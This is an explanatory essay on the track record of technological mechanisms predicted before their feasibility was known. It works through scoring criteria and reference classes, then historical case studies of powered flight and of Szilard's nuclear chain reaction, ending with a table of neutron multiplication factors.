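# The track record of technological mechanisms predicted before anyone knew they were feasible

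## What counts as a mechanism predicted before its feasibility was known

Scientists and inventors have often described how a new technology would work before anyone knew whether it was possible. In September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If an element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles found in the nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, each of the two could set off another reaction, and a large enough mass of the element would keep the process going by itself. Szilard knew of no such element and, according to his recollection reproduced in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, did not see how to find one. Nine years later, he and Enrico Fermi achieved a controlled chain reaction in uranium.

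A *predicted mechanism* is a causal process by which a device would achieve something new, described before anyone knew whether it was feasible. Such predictions have had different outcomes. Powered flight was achieved. Fusion works in the laboratory but is not yet a practical source of electricity. The molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would build products by moving reactive molecules into place under mechanical control, exists only as a design.

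### Wishes, trends and dates

A prediction counts as a mechanism only if it describes the causal process, and many famous predictions do not. In the 1660s Robert Boyle, a founding Fellow of the Royal Society, listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve. "The Prolongation of Life" is first in the Royal Society's (2010) transcription, and "The Art of Flying" follows soon after. Boyle did not say what would keep a flying machine in the air or stop a body from ageing, so both entries are wishes rather than predicted mechanisms.

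Boyle gets a good deal of credit for wishes that later came true. The Royal Society's press release *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) matches items on his list to flight, Kevlar body armour and satellite navigation. It also counts his hope of curing diseases "by transplantation" as part of modern medicine, though the item mentions neither an organ nor an operation. When a wish states no process, a later reader can supply whichever one succeeded. Ferlier (2018) points out that Boyle largely copied the wishes from Francis Bacon. He could copy them unchanged because they contained so little that an experiment could contradict.

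In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocketry, derived an equation for a rocket's motion and used it to argue that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He calculated that the exhaust from liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would be fast enough to carry a rocket away from the Earth, and that the exhaust from gunpowder would not. A sceptic might have refuted the idea by checking the equation or measuring the speed of the exhaust. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026).

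A trend forecast also lacks a mechanism, though it can be very accurate. Someone can predict that computer chips will keep getting faster at the present rate without knowing what will make the next generation faster, and several unrelated inventions may keep the trend going. A successful forecast of this kind is evidence about whether trends persist, but it provides little evidence about whether an untried process will work.

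A predicted date should also be separated from the predicted mechanism, because people who agree about a mechanism can disagree by centuries about when it will arrive. The engineer Eric Drexler argued from the 1980s onwards that physical law permits manufacturing with atomic precision. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, accepts this but guesses that the 27 years since Drexler's first book had covered some 10 to 30 percent of the distance, which would leave one to three centuries to go. He objects that working out what known physics allows, as Drexler does, gives little indication of how fast progress will be. Epoch AI similarly says that showing a plausible engineering pathway, given enough resources, is in some ways easier than predicting when the technology will exist. A claim that fusion power stations will be running by 1980 therefore contains both a mechanism and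 a date, and missing the date does not refute the mechanism.

### Three questions inside "is it feasible?"

When people ask whether a technology is feasible, they may mean physically or practically. A process is *physically feasible* if it can occur under the laws of nature with materials that exist or that people can make. It is *practically feasible* if people can make it do its intended job reliably, at a cost someone will pay.

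A chain reaction was physically feasible, as defined above, long before anyone could build one. Uranium had the same nuclear properties in 1933 as in 1942, and physicists discovered them in the years between. Physical feasibility never changes, although opinions about it do. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), a set of 197 claims in materials science for testing AI systems, uses a definition that depends on the date. It calls a claim feasible if a sufficiently skilled team could achieve it with current knowledge and technology, given appropriate resources. By that standard, a chain reaction was infeasible when Szilard thought of it, because no team knew which element to use, and it became feasible within a decade. *SFBench* requires every assessment to carry a date, because a new technology or insight can make an infeasible claim feasible.

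Building something can also be easier than finding a use for it. In the 1960s and 1970s the United States produced uranium-233, a reactor fuel that can be bred from thorium. physics.info's *Fission* reports an estimate that the government spent about $5.5 billion on 1.5 tonnes of it. The physics was sound, but the material proved more expensive and less useful than natural uranium, and the government planned to bury an unused stock in Nevada.

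Szilard distinguished whether nuclear power was possible from whether it would be worthwhile. In January 1939, just after he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, he wrote a letter, excerpted on physics.info, about the discovery's possible uses. He thought it might make nuclear power possible, but this did not excite him much, because the investment would probably cost too much if the process gave back only two or three times the energy put in. He was more hopeful about the larger releases of energy that he thought the discovery might lead to, though he also feared them because they might be used in bombs.

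Decades can also pass between a demonstration and a dependable service. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo robotaxis in 2012. Waymo now carries passengers in San Francisco, but its fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in the city, and on a recent trip the car left Brooks somewhere other than his house. Brooks treats laboratory demonstration, deployment at scale and effects on the economy as separate stages, and says the last takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment. Practical feasibility is a much lower standard, which a machine meets if it does its job for paying customers, even if most people never buy one.

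### The rule for entry and the four scores

Measuring how often predicted mechanisms succeed requires deciding which cases to count without looking at how they turned out. A case counts if someone described a causal process in public or in a dated document, informed people at the time could reasonably have doubted that it would work, and later observers can judge the outcome.

A prediction counts only if a document from the time records it, because inventors can misremember having been right. Szilard recalled years afterwards that he had thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in 1933, but the firmer evidence is the patent application he filed in 1934. The document doesn't have to have been published. Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, so requiring publication would exclude one of the best-known cases.

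The requirement of reasonable doubt rules out a slightly longer bridge of a familiar type, because engineers already know it will stand, and a perpetual-motion machine proposed today, because the conservation of energy forbids it. Cases between these are harder to judge. *Progress in revolutionary propulsion physics* (2011), a survey of speculative ideas for driving spacecraft, notes that a revolutionary idea can at first look as nonsensical as a genuine mistake, and that assessing feasibility impartially on an unfamiliar topic is as difficult as a research task. The test therefore has to be what people could reasonably believe on the evidence of the time, regardless of who turned out to be right. Szilard found little support for a research project on chain reactions, according to a biographical note from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. The physicists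 who turned him down in 1934 had reason to doubt him, because he could not name an element that would sustain such a reaction.

To be scored, a description must be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "Unlimited energy from empty space" is too vague because it doesn't specify a process to look for.

Each case in the class then gets one of four scores.

| Score | What it requires | Example |
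|---|---|---|
| Realized in practice | The mechanism does its intended job reliably, at a cost someone pays | Tsiolkovsky's liquid-fuelled rocket |
| Shown physically but not yet practical | Experiments have produced the process, but nobody can yet put it to its intended use at an acceptable cost | Fusion power |
| Open | Nobody has produced the process, and nobody has shown it to be impossible | The molecular assembler |
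| Ruled out | Measurement or well-established theory shows that the process, as described, cannot do what its proposer said | A chain reaction in beryllium, an early candidate of Szilard's |

These four scores record what has happened so far, whereas the experts in *SFBench* rated claims on a five-point scale, from −2 to 2, by judging whether a team could do something. Each of the four scores needs a date because an open case can close at any time.

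People score mechanisms as "ruled out" too freely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper that is itself sceptical about the speed of AI progress, points out that a proof of impossibility has to cover every configuration of a technology, including those nobody has imagined yet. Beryllium's failure, for example, ruled out a chain reaction in beryllium but not in other elements. Szilard went on to test indium, which also failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because, as he says in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he "couldn't make the process work". Within weeks he heard about the splitting of uranium, and on 26 January he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal. If an inventor giving up counted as a refutation, the chain reaction would have been scored as a failure a few weeks before it became an urgent topic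 in physics. A company's failure doesn't refute a mechanism either. Brooks notes that every company formed to commercialize Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passenger capsules through tubes with most of the air pumped out, has shut down. That is evidence about cost and demand, but it doesn't show that the scheme is physically impossible.

The more loosely someone describes a mechanism, the harder it is to rule out. Many failed experiments would not have refuted "a chain reaction in some element or other." It is probably fairest to judge a prediction at the level of detail its proposer treated as essential. Szilard would then get credit for the chain of multiplying neutrons but not for suggesting beryllium. This method is still somewhat generous, because it is easier to see which details were essential once the mechanism has worked.

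### Reference classes and base rates

A *reference class* is a group of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to inform a forecast about it, and a *base rate* is the share of that class that had a given outcome. Suppose a commuter who changes trains every morning wants to know whether she will make tomorrow's connection. She made it on 34 of the last 40 mornings, so the base rate is 85 percent. But snow is forecast for tomorrow, and she made it on only five of the ten snowy mornings among those 40. Those mornings are more like tomorrow, and their base rate is 50 percent, but ten mornings are not many to base an estimate on. She can't calculate which class is the right one. She has to weigh how similar the cases are against how many there are, and reasonable people will weigh these differently.

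Predicted mechanisms are harder to judge than trains because many of the cases are unfinished. Suppose that out of twenty mechanisms, ten are realized, two are shown physically, six are open and two are ruled out. The success rate is 50 percent across all twenty, but 83 percent across the twelve that have reached a final verdict. The higher figure is probably too high, because one working machine is enough to establish success, whereas failure is seldom as clear. A hopeless mechanism can stay open for a century if nobody tries to prove it impossible. The lower figure is too low because it counts every unfinished case as a failure.

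The count also depends on which predictions people remember. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio and television through three satellites as evidence that careful engineering speculation can work, but concedes that it picked the examples to make this point and that the failed attempts might look much less encouraging. This is *selection bias*, which arises when some outcomes, usually successes, are more likely to be remembered and counted. Brooks, by contrast, says that in his experience extraordinary hype is far more common than extraordinary technology. Both may be right about the cases they have in mind, but neither has a list of cases chosen by a rule that ignores the outcome.

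Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that are in turn better at building the next, also counts as a predicted mechanism. People have described the causal loop, but nobody yet knows whether it can sustain itself. The record of earlier mechanisms gives a starting estimate of its chances, which evidence about AI can then raise or lower.

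## Powered flight, which birds had shown to be possible

Sir George Cayley, a scientifically educated English country squire, described the main parts of the aeroplane a century before anyone flew one. By 1799 he had worked out the forces involved and engraved them on a small disc. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *George Cayley*, he saw that lift has to balance the machine's weight and that thrust has to overcome drag, or air resistance. Earlier designers had mostly copied birds, whose flapping wings provide both lift and thrust. Cayley separated the two, proposing a fixed wing for lift and an engine to drive the machine forward.

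Cayley published his reasoning in *On Aerial Navigation*, which appeared in three parts in 1809 and 1810. When a slightly tilted wing moves through the air, the air presses on it at right angles to its surface. Most of that force points upwards and supports the weight, while a small part points backwards and slows the machine. Cayley took his figure for the force from the rook, which he had weighed and measured. A rook carries about a pound on each square foot of wing and can skim without flapping at about 35 feet per second (24 mph). He calculated that a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, on 200 square feet of cloth tilted at six degrees, would stay up at that speed if pulled forward with a force of 21 pounds.

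### What Cayley did not know

Cayley thought powered flight needed only the work of skilled craftsmen. He expected people to travel by air soon, with their families and goods, at 20 to 100 miles per hour. The speeds were about right for early aeroplanes, but powered flight took another century because Cayley had no light engine, no way for a pilot to keep control, and only rough figures for lift.

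By Cayley's own numbers, a steam engine would have been too heavy for his machine. Pulling with 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes about one and a third horsepower, even before counting the resistance of the pilot's body and the frame. Cayley estimated that a light one-horsepower steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh about 160 pounds. The engine he needed would therefore have weighed more than 200 pounds, as much as the whole loaded machine. He missed this because he relied on a news report that a Viennese watchmaker, Jacob Degen, had raised himself into the air by muscle power. The report left out the balloon that supported most of Degen's weight. If one man's effort could lift one man, as the report implied, then an engine that did the work of six men and weighed as much as one could lift five more.

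Cayley believed he had already solved control. He wrote that he had long since achieved "perfect steadiness, safety, and steerage", and described a large white glider sailing from a hilltop in whatever direction he had set with its rudder. But making a glider hold a course down a hill is much easier than enabling a pilot to recover from a gust.

*The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003), a documentary history of aerodynamics, suggests that Cayley turned to balloons and airships for the next four decades because of the engine problem. He returned to gliders in the 1840s, and in 1853 one of them carried his reluctant coachman across a small valley.

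### Gliders, models and large engines

By the 1890s inventors were working on separate parts of the problem. Hiram Maxim, who had made a fortune from the machine gun, concentrated on power. In 1894 his four-ton biplane, with two steam engines of 180 horsepower each, rose a few inches from its track and crashed into a guide rail. It had no effective controls, so more power would not have helped much.

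Between 1891 and 1896, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 unpowered glides, some longer than 1,000 feet. He showed that wings could carry a person and that a person could learn to use them. He steered by swinging his body to shift the glider's centre of gravity. In 1896 a gust pitched the nose up, the wings stalled (lost their lift), and he died of his injuries. As Hansen and colleagues point out, shifting one's weight also becomes less effective as the aircraft gets larger, so the method could not have led to a big machine even if he had survived.

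In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flew a 30-pound steam-powered model with no pilot, Aerodrome No. 5, more than half a mile over the Potomac River. The flight showed that an engine could keep a heavier-than-air machine up. Langley assumed that he could scale the design up directly, and fitted a full-sized version with a 52-horsepower engine. It fell into the river in October 1903 and again on 8 December, after the government had spent $75,000. Glenn Curtiss's team got the machine into the air in 1914, and its supporters announced that the 1903 design had been airworthy. The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect* rejects this claim because the team had altered the aircraft first.

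### The Wrights and the lift equation

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, treated control as the main problem. They expected the growing motor industry to produce a suitable engine by the time they needed one. Most of their contemporaries had concluded from Lilienthal's death that an aircraft must keep itself stable. The Wrights accepted an aircraft that was unstable, like a bicycle, if the pilot could correct it. In 1899 they built a kite whose wings they could twist from the ground. The twist increased the lift on one side and reduced it on the other, which rolled the kite. They had seen buzzards twist their wing tips in the same way after a gust.

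Their first gliders responded to the controls, though not always well, but produced far too little lift. The brothers had designed them with the accepted equation:

**L = k × S × V² × C**

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the speed through the air in miles per hour. The air-pressure coefficient, k, multiplied by V², gives the force in pounds on each square foot of a flat plate that faces the wind squarely. The lift coefficient, C, is the wing's lift per square foot as a fraction of that force, and depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, the Wrights took k from the work of John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer, and C from Lilienthal, and came to suspect both values.

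According to NASA, the Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift itself and a pilot, 250 pounds in all, in a 15 mph wind. It could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even when they tilted it much more steeply than planned. From their measurements, the brothers concluded that k, the coefficient in the lift equation, was about 0.0033 rather than the traditional 0.005. The modern value is 0.00326.

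Correcting k alone lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, which is still well above what the Wrights observed. The remaining error had to be in C, and they needed new measurements to find it. In late 1901 they built a six-foot wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and tested about 200 wing shapes.

In 1809 Cayley whirled a one-square-foot plate on a five-foot arm and found less air resistance than Smeaton had. His result is about 0.0039 in the Wrights' units, compared with Smeaton's 0.005. By the Wrights' time this better value had been in print for 90 years, but designers had gone on using Smeaton's. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission is therefore not quite right to say that 0.005 had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years.

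The Flyer, the powered machine of 1903, shows how much the coefficient mattered. It had about 510 square feet of wing. At 30 mph, with C at 0.5, the corrected coefficient gives

0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 760 pounds,

and the traditional one gives about 1,150 pounds. The Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. A designer who trusted 0.005 would have thought 333 square feet of wing enough for that weight at 30 mph, and the machine would then have needed about 37 mph to stay up.

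NASA lists a wing area of 47 square metres (506 square feet), a weight of 3,352 newtons (754 pounds) and a cruising speed of 15 metres per second (34 mph) for the Flyer, which agree with most of these inputs. Speed is the least certain input and matters most, because the equation squares it. On its longest flight, the Flyer covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, a ground speed of about 10 mph. The brothers measured the headwind at 20½ mph near the ground, and the weather station measured 24 mph higher up. Adding the wind to the ground speed gives an airspeed between 30 and 34 mph.

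At the higher speed the wings would have needed a C of only 0.4, which a pilot gets by holding them at a flatter angle. Cayley's rook works out at a C of about 0.55, so 0.5 is reasonable for a curved wing. The close match between 760 and 750 pounds is therefore partly luck, but the traditional coefficient would have been 50% larger than the true one at any speed.

### From the 1902 glider to a machine someone would buy

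The 1902 glider, with wings chosen from the tunnel results, produced the lift the brothers wanted. They gave it a movable rudder linked to the wing-twisting mechanism, so the pilot could work both together. They spent the season practising turns and recoveries, and they patented this glider rather than the powered machine.

The Wright brothers spent another year on propulsion. They treated a propeller as a rotating wing and designed it from their own tables. They calculated how much power they needed and stopped developing the engine once it delivered about 12 horsepower for 200 pounds of weight. This was roughly 16 pounds per horsepower without fuel, a tenth of Cayley's estimate for steam. Other people had already done much of this work. The glider builder Octave Chanute noted soon after 1900, in an article reproduced by Today in Science History, that petrol engines were becoming lighter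 and more efficient. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* reports Brian Potter's estimate that engines made the aeroplane possible from the late 1880s.

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the Wright brothers made four flights from level ground. Orville's first lasted about 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. Wilbur's last took almost a minute and ended when he turned the front rudder too far and touched the sand. These flights proved that a powered aircraft could carry a person, 104 years after George Cayley engraved his design for a fixed-wing aircraft on a silver disc.

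The Flyer was still of no practical use. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* dates the first practical aeroplane to October 1905, when the Wrights' third machine could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour. In August 1909, after trials at Fort Myer in Virginia, the US Army bought an aircraft and the training of two pilots for $30,000. On the scale used for the other cases, flight was "realized in practice" by then at the latest.

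### What the sceptics had said

Later writers have disagreed about how much the famous statements against flight show about expert judgement in general. The statements are quite different kinds of claim.

In December 1896, seven months after Langley's model had flown, the kite enthusiast Baden Baden-Powell invited Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of his day, to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin's reply, which Pritchard reproduces in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*, was that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of. His expectation about the trials was a fair short-term forecast, since Lilienthal was dead and none of the prominent projects of 1896 produced a working aeroplane. But he gave no argument for his much broader doubt about whether flight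 would ever come to anything.

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger machine has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area. He concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

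The geometry is correct, but Newcomb left out speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support its weight by flying 41 percent faster. It then needs about eleven times the power for eight times the weight, a disadvantage Langley ran into when he enlarged his model. To show that this ruled out a man-carrying machine, Newcomb would have needed figures for engines and wings, and the figures he gave were poor. He imagined a stiff metal sheet 20 metres square, or 400 square metres. The Flyer flew with 47 square metres of cloth on a wooden frame. Langley's model already weighed 30 pounds, far more than an insect.

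In October 1903, in passages transcribed in Beaty's *Re: Newcomb's paper* (1999), Newcomb added that the pilot would be 150 pounds of dead weight that no bird has to carry. He also asked how an aeroplane could ever land, reasoning that its speed holds it up, so it must fall once it slows down. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes his belief that no inventor had dealt with this difficulty even on paper. Lilienthal had by then landed gliders about 2,000 times. A glider can descend gradually without losing speed, and near the ground the pilot raises the nose, which increases the lift coefficient C as the speed V falls.

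Newcomb's best-known statement is narrower than people tend to remember. He wrote that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practicable machine in which men would fly long distances. His claim was about practical feasibility with the materials of the time. Beaty dates it to 1906, after the Wrights had flown for half an hour. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it in 1911.

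He also doubted that flight would be useful. He thought that a Bostonian with wings would reach New York no faster or more cheaply than by train, and that a flying machine would never carry more than its owner. These doubts could have been right even if flight was possible, and they proved wrong for different reasons, as engines and airframes improved.

Two days after Langley's first failure, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903) supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, or ten thousand years if the bird had no wings. It suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might then need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine, but gave no reason for multiplying by a thousand. Its main mistake was to treat invention as slower than evolution, although an inventor can measure a wing,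 discard it and try another the same afternoon. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared, as Funnell (2025) notes in *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*.

Wilbur Wright also got the date wrong. In a 1908 speech in Paris, quoted by Great Aviation Quotes, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He had the right mechanism and knew as much about gliding as anyone alive, but the poor lift of that year's glider had discouraged him. Within months, the same disappointing measurements led the brothers to run wind tunnel experiments. Wilbur was recalling his remark seven years later, so the exact number may not be reliable, but the remark is good evidence that someone can be close to success without knowing it.

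### What birds proved and what they left open

A *natural example* is something in nature that already does what a predicted mechanism is meant to do. Birds proved that an object heavier than air can hold itself up by moving wings through it. Soaring birds also proved that a wing can give lift without flapping, which was more useful for Cayley's design. Measurements of birds were usable too, since the rook's wing performed much as the Flyer's did.

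Birds did not show that any engine could replace their muscles. Cayley estimated that a bird's breast muscles provide more than two-thirds of its muscular strength, while the muscles a man could apply to wings would make up no more than a tenth of his mass. Anyone who tried to fly like a bird by strapping on wings was therefore bound to fail.

Birds also left open whether something as heavy as a man could fly. Newcomb wrote that "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", and he was right on this point, because the condor, the largest flier he knew of, weighs much less than a man. But he was wrong to treat the condor as a sign of where the limit lay, because the largest flying animal shows only what muscle and evolution have achieved. There was also some evidence against him in nature. *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, a nineteenth-century Scientific American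 article, reported a French study which found that heavier flying animals have less wing area for their weight, so wing area does not have to grow in proportion to weight.

Competent observers watched the same birds and disagreed about how they controlled their flight. In 1895 Chanute wrote in a letter, also reproduced by Pritchard, that he believed the balance of soaring vultures to be largely automatic. He later designed gliders that would steady themselves. Wilbur Wright measured the slopes and winds in which buzzards soared, and found that their wings did nothing that a man-made wing could not do. The birds' skill impressed him, and he concluded in 1903 that the problem of soaring was "not so much one of better wings as of better operators". More birdwatching would probably not have settled the disagreement, because an observer on the ground cannot easily tell a reflex from a deliberate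 correction. The Wrights' 1902 glider showed that a person could learn to make the corrections.

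## The nuclear chain reaction, which turned on one unmeasured number

By 1933 physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that the chemist Frederick Soddy commented as early as 1902 on how much energy radioactive substances give off. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. A year later Ernest Rutherford, who went on to discover the atomic nucleus, wrote that a little matter would yield a great deal of energy if anyone could control how fast radioactive elements decay. Nobody could control that rate, and Soddy pointed out that, unlike in an explosive, the break-up of one radioactive atom does not set off the next.

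Two discoveries at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge in 1932 gave physicists new ways to reach the nucleus. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and James Chadwick identified the neutron. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, but neutrons have no charge, so even a slow one can enter a nucleus.

### What Rutherford meant by "moonshine"

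In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the *Times* report and notes that Rutherford was discussing proton beams like Cockcroft and Walton's.

He was right about such beams. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts when it splits, much more than the proton carries, but only about one proton in 100 million splits a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the machine uses about six million times as much energy as the splitting nuclei release.

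It is harder to tell whether Rutherford meant to rule out other methods. Badash and colleagues quote a version of his remark limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. But the editors' notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) cite a biography in which he says "we are not likely ever to be able" to control commercially useful atomic energy.

The historian John Jenkin, whose argument the Backreaction post summarizes, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. There is some evidence for this, since around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. However, in a public lecture in 1936 he said that neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow ones using little energy,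 which is odd if he was trying to hide the idea. He also wrote to an old friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The simpler explanation is probably that he doubted it would work but was not certain.

### The right process and the wrong elements

Newspaper reports of the speech set Szilard thinking about the chain reaction. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also saw the possibility. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed to be if the reactions relied on charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". Badash and colleagues think that only Szilard took the idea seriously enough to work on it.

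The patent applications Szilard filed from March 1934 onward described how such a reaction would behave and introduced the idea of a critical mass. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of material. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of them escapes, and above a certain size enough stay inside to keep the reaction going. This reasoning holds for any element that releases enough neutrons, so Szilard could work it out before he had found one.

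Szilard's first candidate was beryllium because, according to the published figures, its nucleus weighed more than the pieces it would break into. Breaking it up should therefore have released energy, and he thought a neutron might trigger the breakup. Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium, one of the pieces, was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable.

He suspected indium because neutrons made it radioactive in more ways than its known isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons) could explain. His 1938 experiments in Rochester, New York, explained this without any splitting.

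In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that the patent also relied partly on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and that some of its reactions would have released no energy. An early draft named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy, but Szilard inferred this from their ordinary radioactivity and did not expect either to split in two. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to see Szilard as something of a crank.

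Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements and estimated the cost at £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Wellerstein is unsure what the search would have achieved, because Szilard was better at theory than at experiments and planned to start a long way from uranium. Szilard might still have succeeded, because he would have been looking for extra neutrons, which uranium gives off when it splits. Fermi's group in Rome was already splitting uranium with neutrons in the mid-1930s but didn't realize it, because they were looking for new radioactive elements.

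### Fission and Fermi's ten percent

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus, so the uranium must have broken in two. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that a heavy nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and a neutron can stretch it until the electrical repulsion between its two ends splits it. They calculated that each split, or *fission*, releases about 200 million electronvolts. Frisch detected the fragments in January 1939.

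A slow neutron could therefore release over ten times as much energy as a proton did by splitting lithium, and it needed no accelerator. Nobody yet knew how many new neutrons each fission gives off. Szilard expected some, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, which leaves the fragments with too many. But a fragment can also correct the imbalance by turning neutrons into protons, so this reasoning could not show how many neutrons would be released.

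Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University in New York. Szilard, who was also in the city, asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi to keep the subject secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

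Szilard told this story about twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact. It is also unclear whether the ten percent referred to the release of neutrons or to a working chain reaction, which needed more than the release of neutrons. Fermi soon became less dismissive, and by 24 February a news release was quoting him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

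Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. Szilard's view was about how to act, so someone who accepted Fermi's ten percent estimate could have agreed with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, argues that the estimate itself was too low.

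### The measurements of 1939

Fission neutrons are hard to count because an experimenter has to fire many neutrons at uranium to cause a few fissions, and then has to tell the two groups apart. Szilard solved this by using beryllium as a source of slow neutrons. In 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers had used a London hospital's radium to show that gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. Fission neutrons are fast, so any fast neutrons that appeared when he exposed uranium to this source had to come from the uranium.

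Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. On the afternoon of 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn, who had built a suitable detector at Columbia, saw fast neutrons from fission. Fermi and Herbert Anderson borrowed the source and found them with a different experiment. In Paris, Hans Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski had also detected them, and published first.

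The groups' estimates of how many neutrons each fission released differed a good deal. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick collects them in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

| Measurement, 1939–40 | Neutrons per fission |
|---|---|
| Halban and colleagues, Paris | 3.5 ± 0.7 |
| Anderson and Fermi, New York | 2.2 |
| Zinn and Szilard, New York | 2.3 |
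| Modern value | 2.41 |

The New York figures were more accurate but less encouraging. With about two neutrons per fission, a chain reaction looked "only barely possible", as Weart puts it.

Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships not to publish such results. British and American scientists mostly agreed, but Joliot's group refused. Katja Grace later wrote a case study of the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, to see whether it held lessons for other disruptive technologies. She concluded, according to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, that Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction and a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but that his secret patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. She thinks Joliot's paper led several countries to start nuclear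 weapons programmes, and that Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German one, though perhaps without much effect on the outcome. Szilard gained little from his early prediction until 1939, when he knew at once what to measure.

### Why two neutrons are barely enough

Most neutrons never cause a fission, so a chain reaction is not certain even though each fission releases more than two neutrons and needs only one to cause the next. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Physicists calculate k by multiplying the number of neutrons per fission by the share that survives each kind of loss.

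Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Nearly all the rest, about 0.7 percent, is uranium-235, which splits readily when hit by slow neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a *moderator*, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons that collide with them. The values below are approximate round figures for uranium in a large pile of graphite, a form of carbon.

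| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission | 2.41 |
| Gain from the few fissions that fast neutrons cause | × 1.03 |
| Share of neutrons that escape capture while slowing down | × 0.88 |
| Share of slow neutrons that uranium absorbs, instead of graphite or impurities | × 0.88 |
| Share of those absorptions that cause fission | × 0.555 |
| Share of neutrons that do not leak out of the pile | × 0.94 |
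| **Multiplication factor, k** | **≈ 1.003** |

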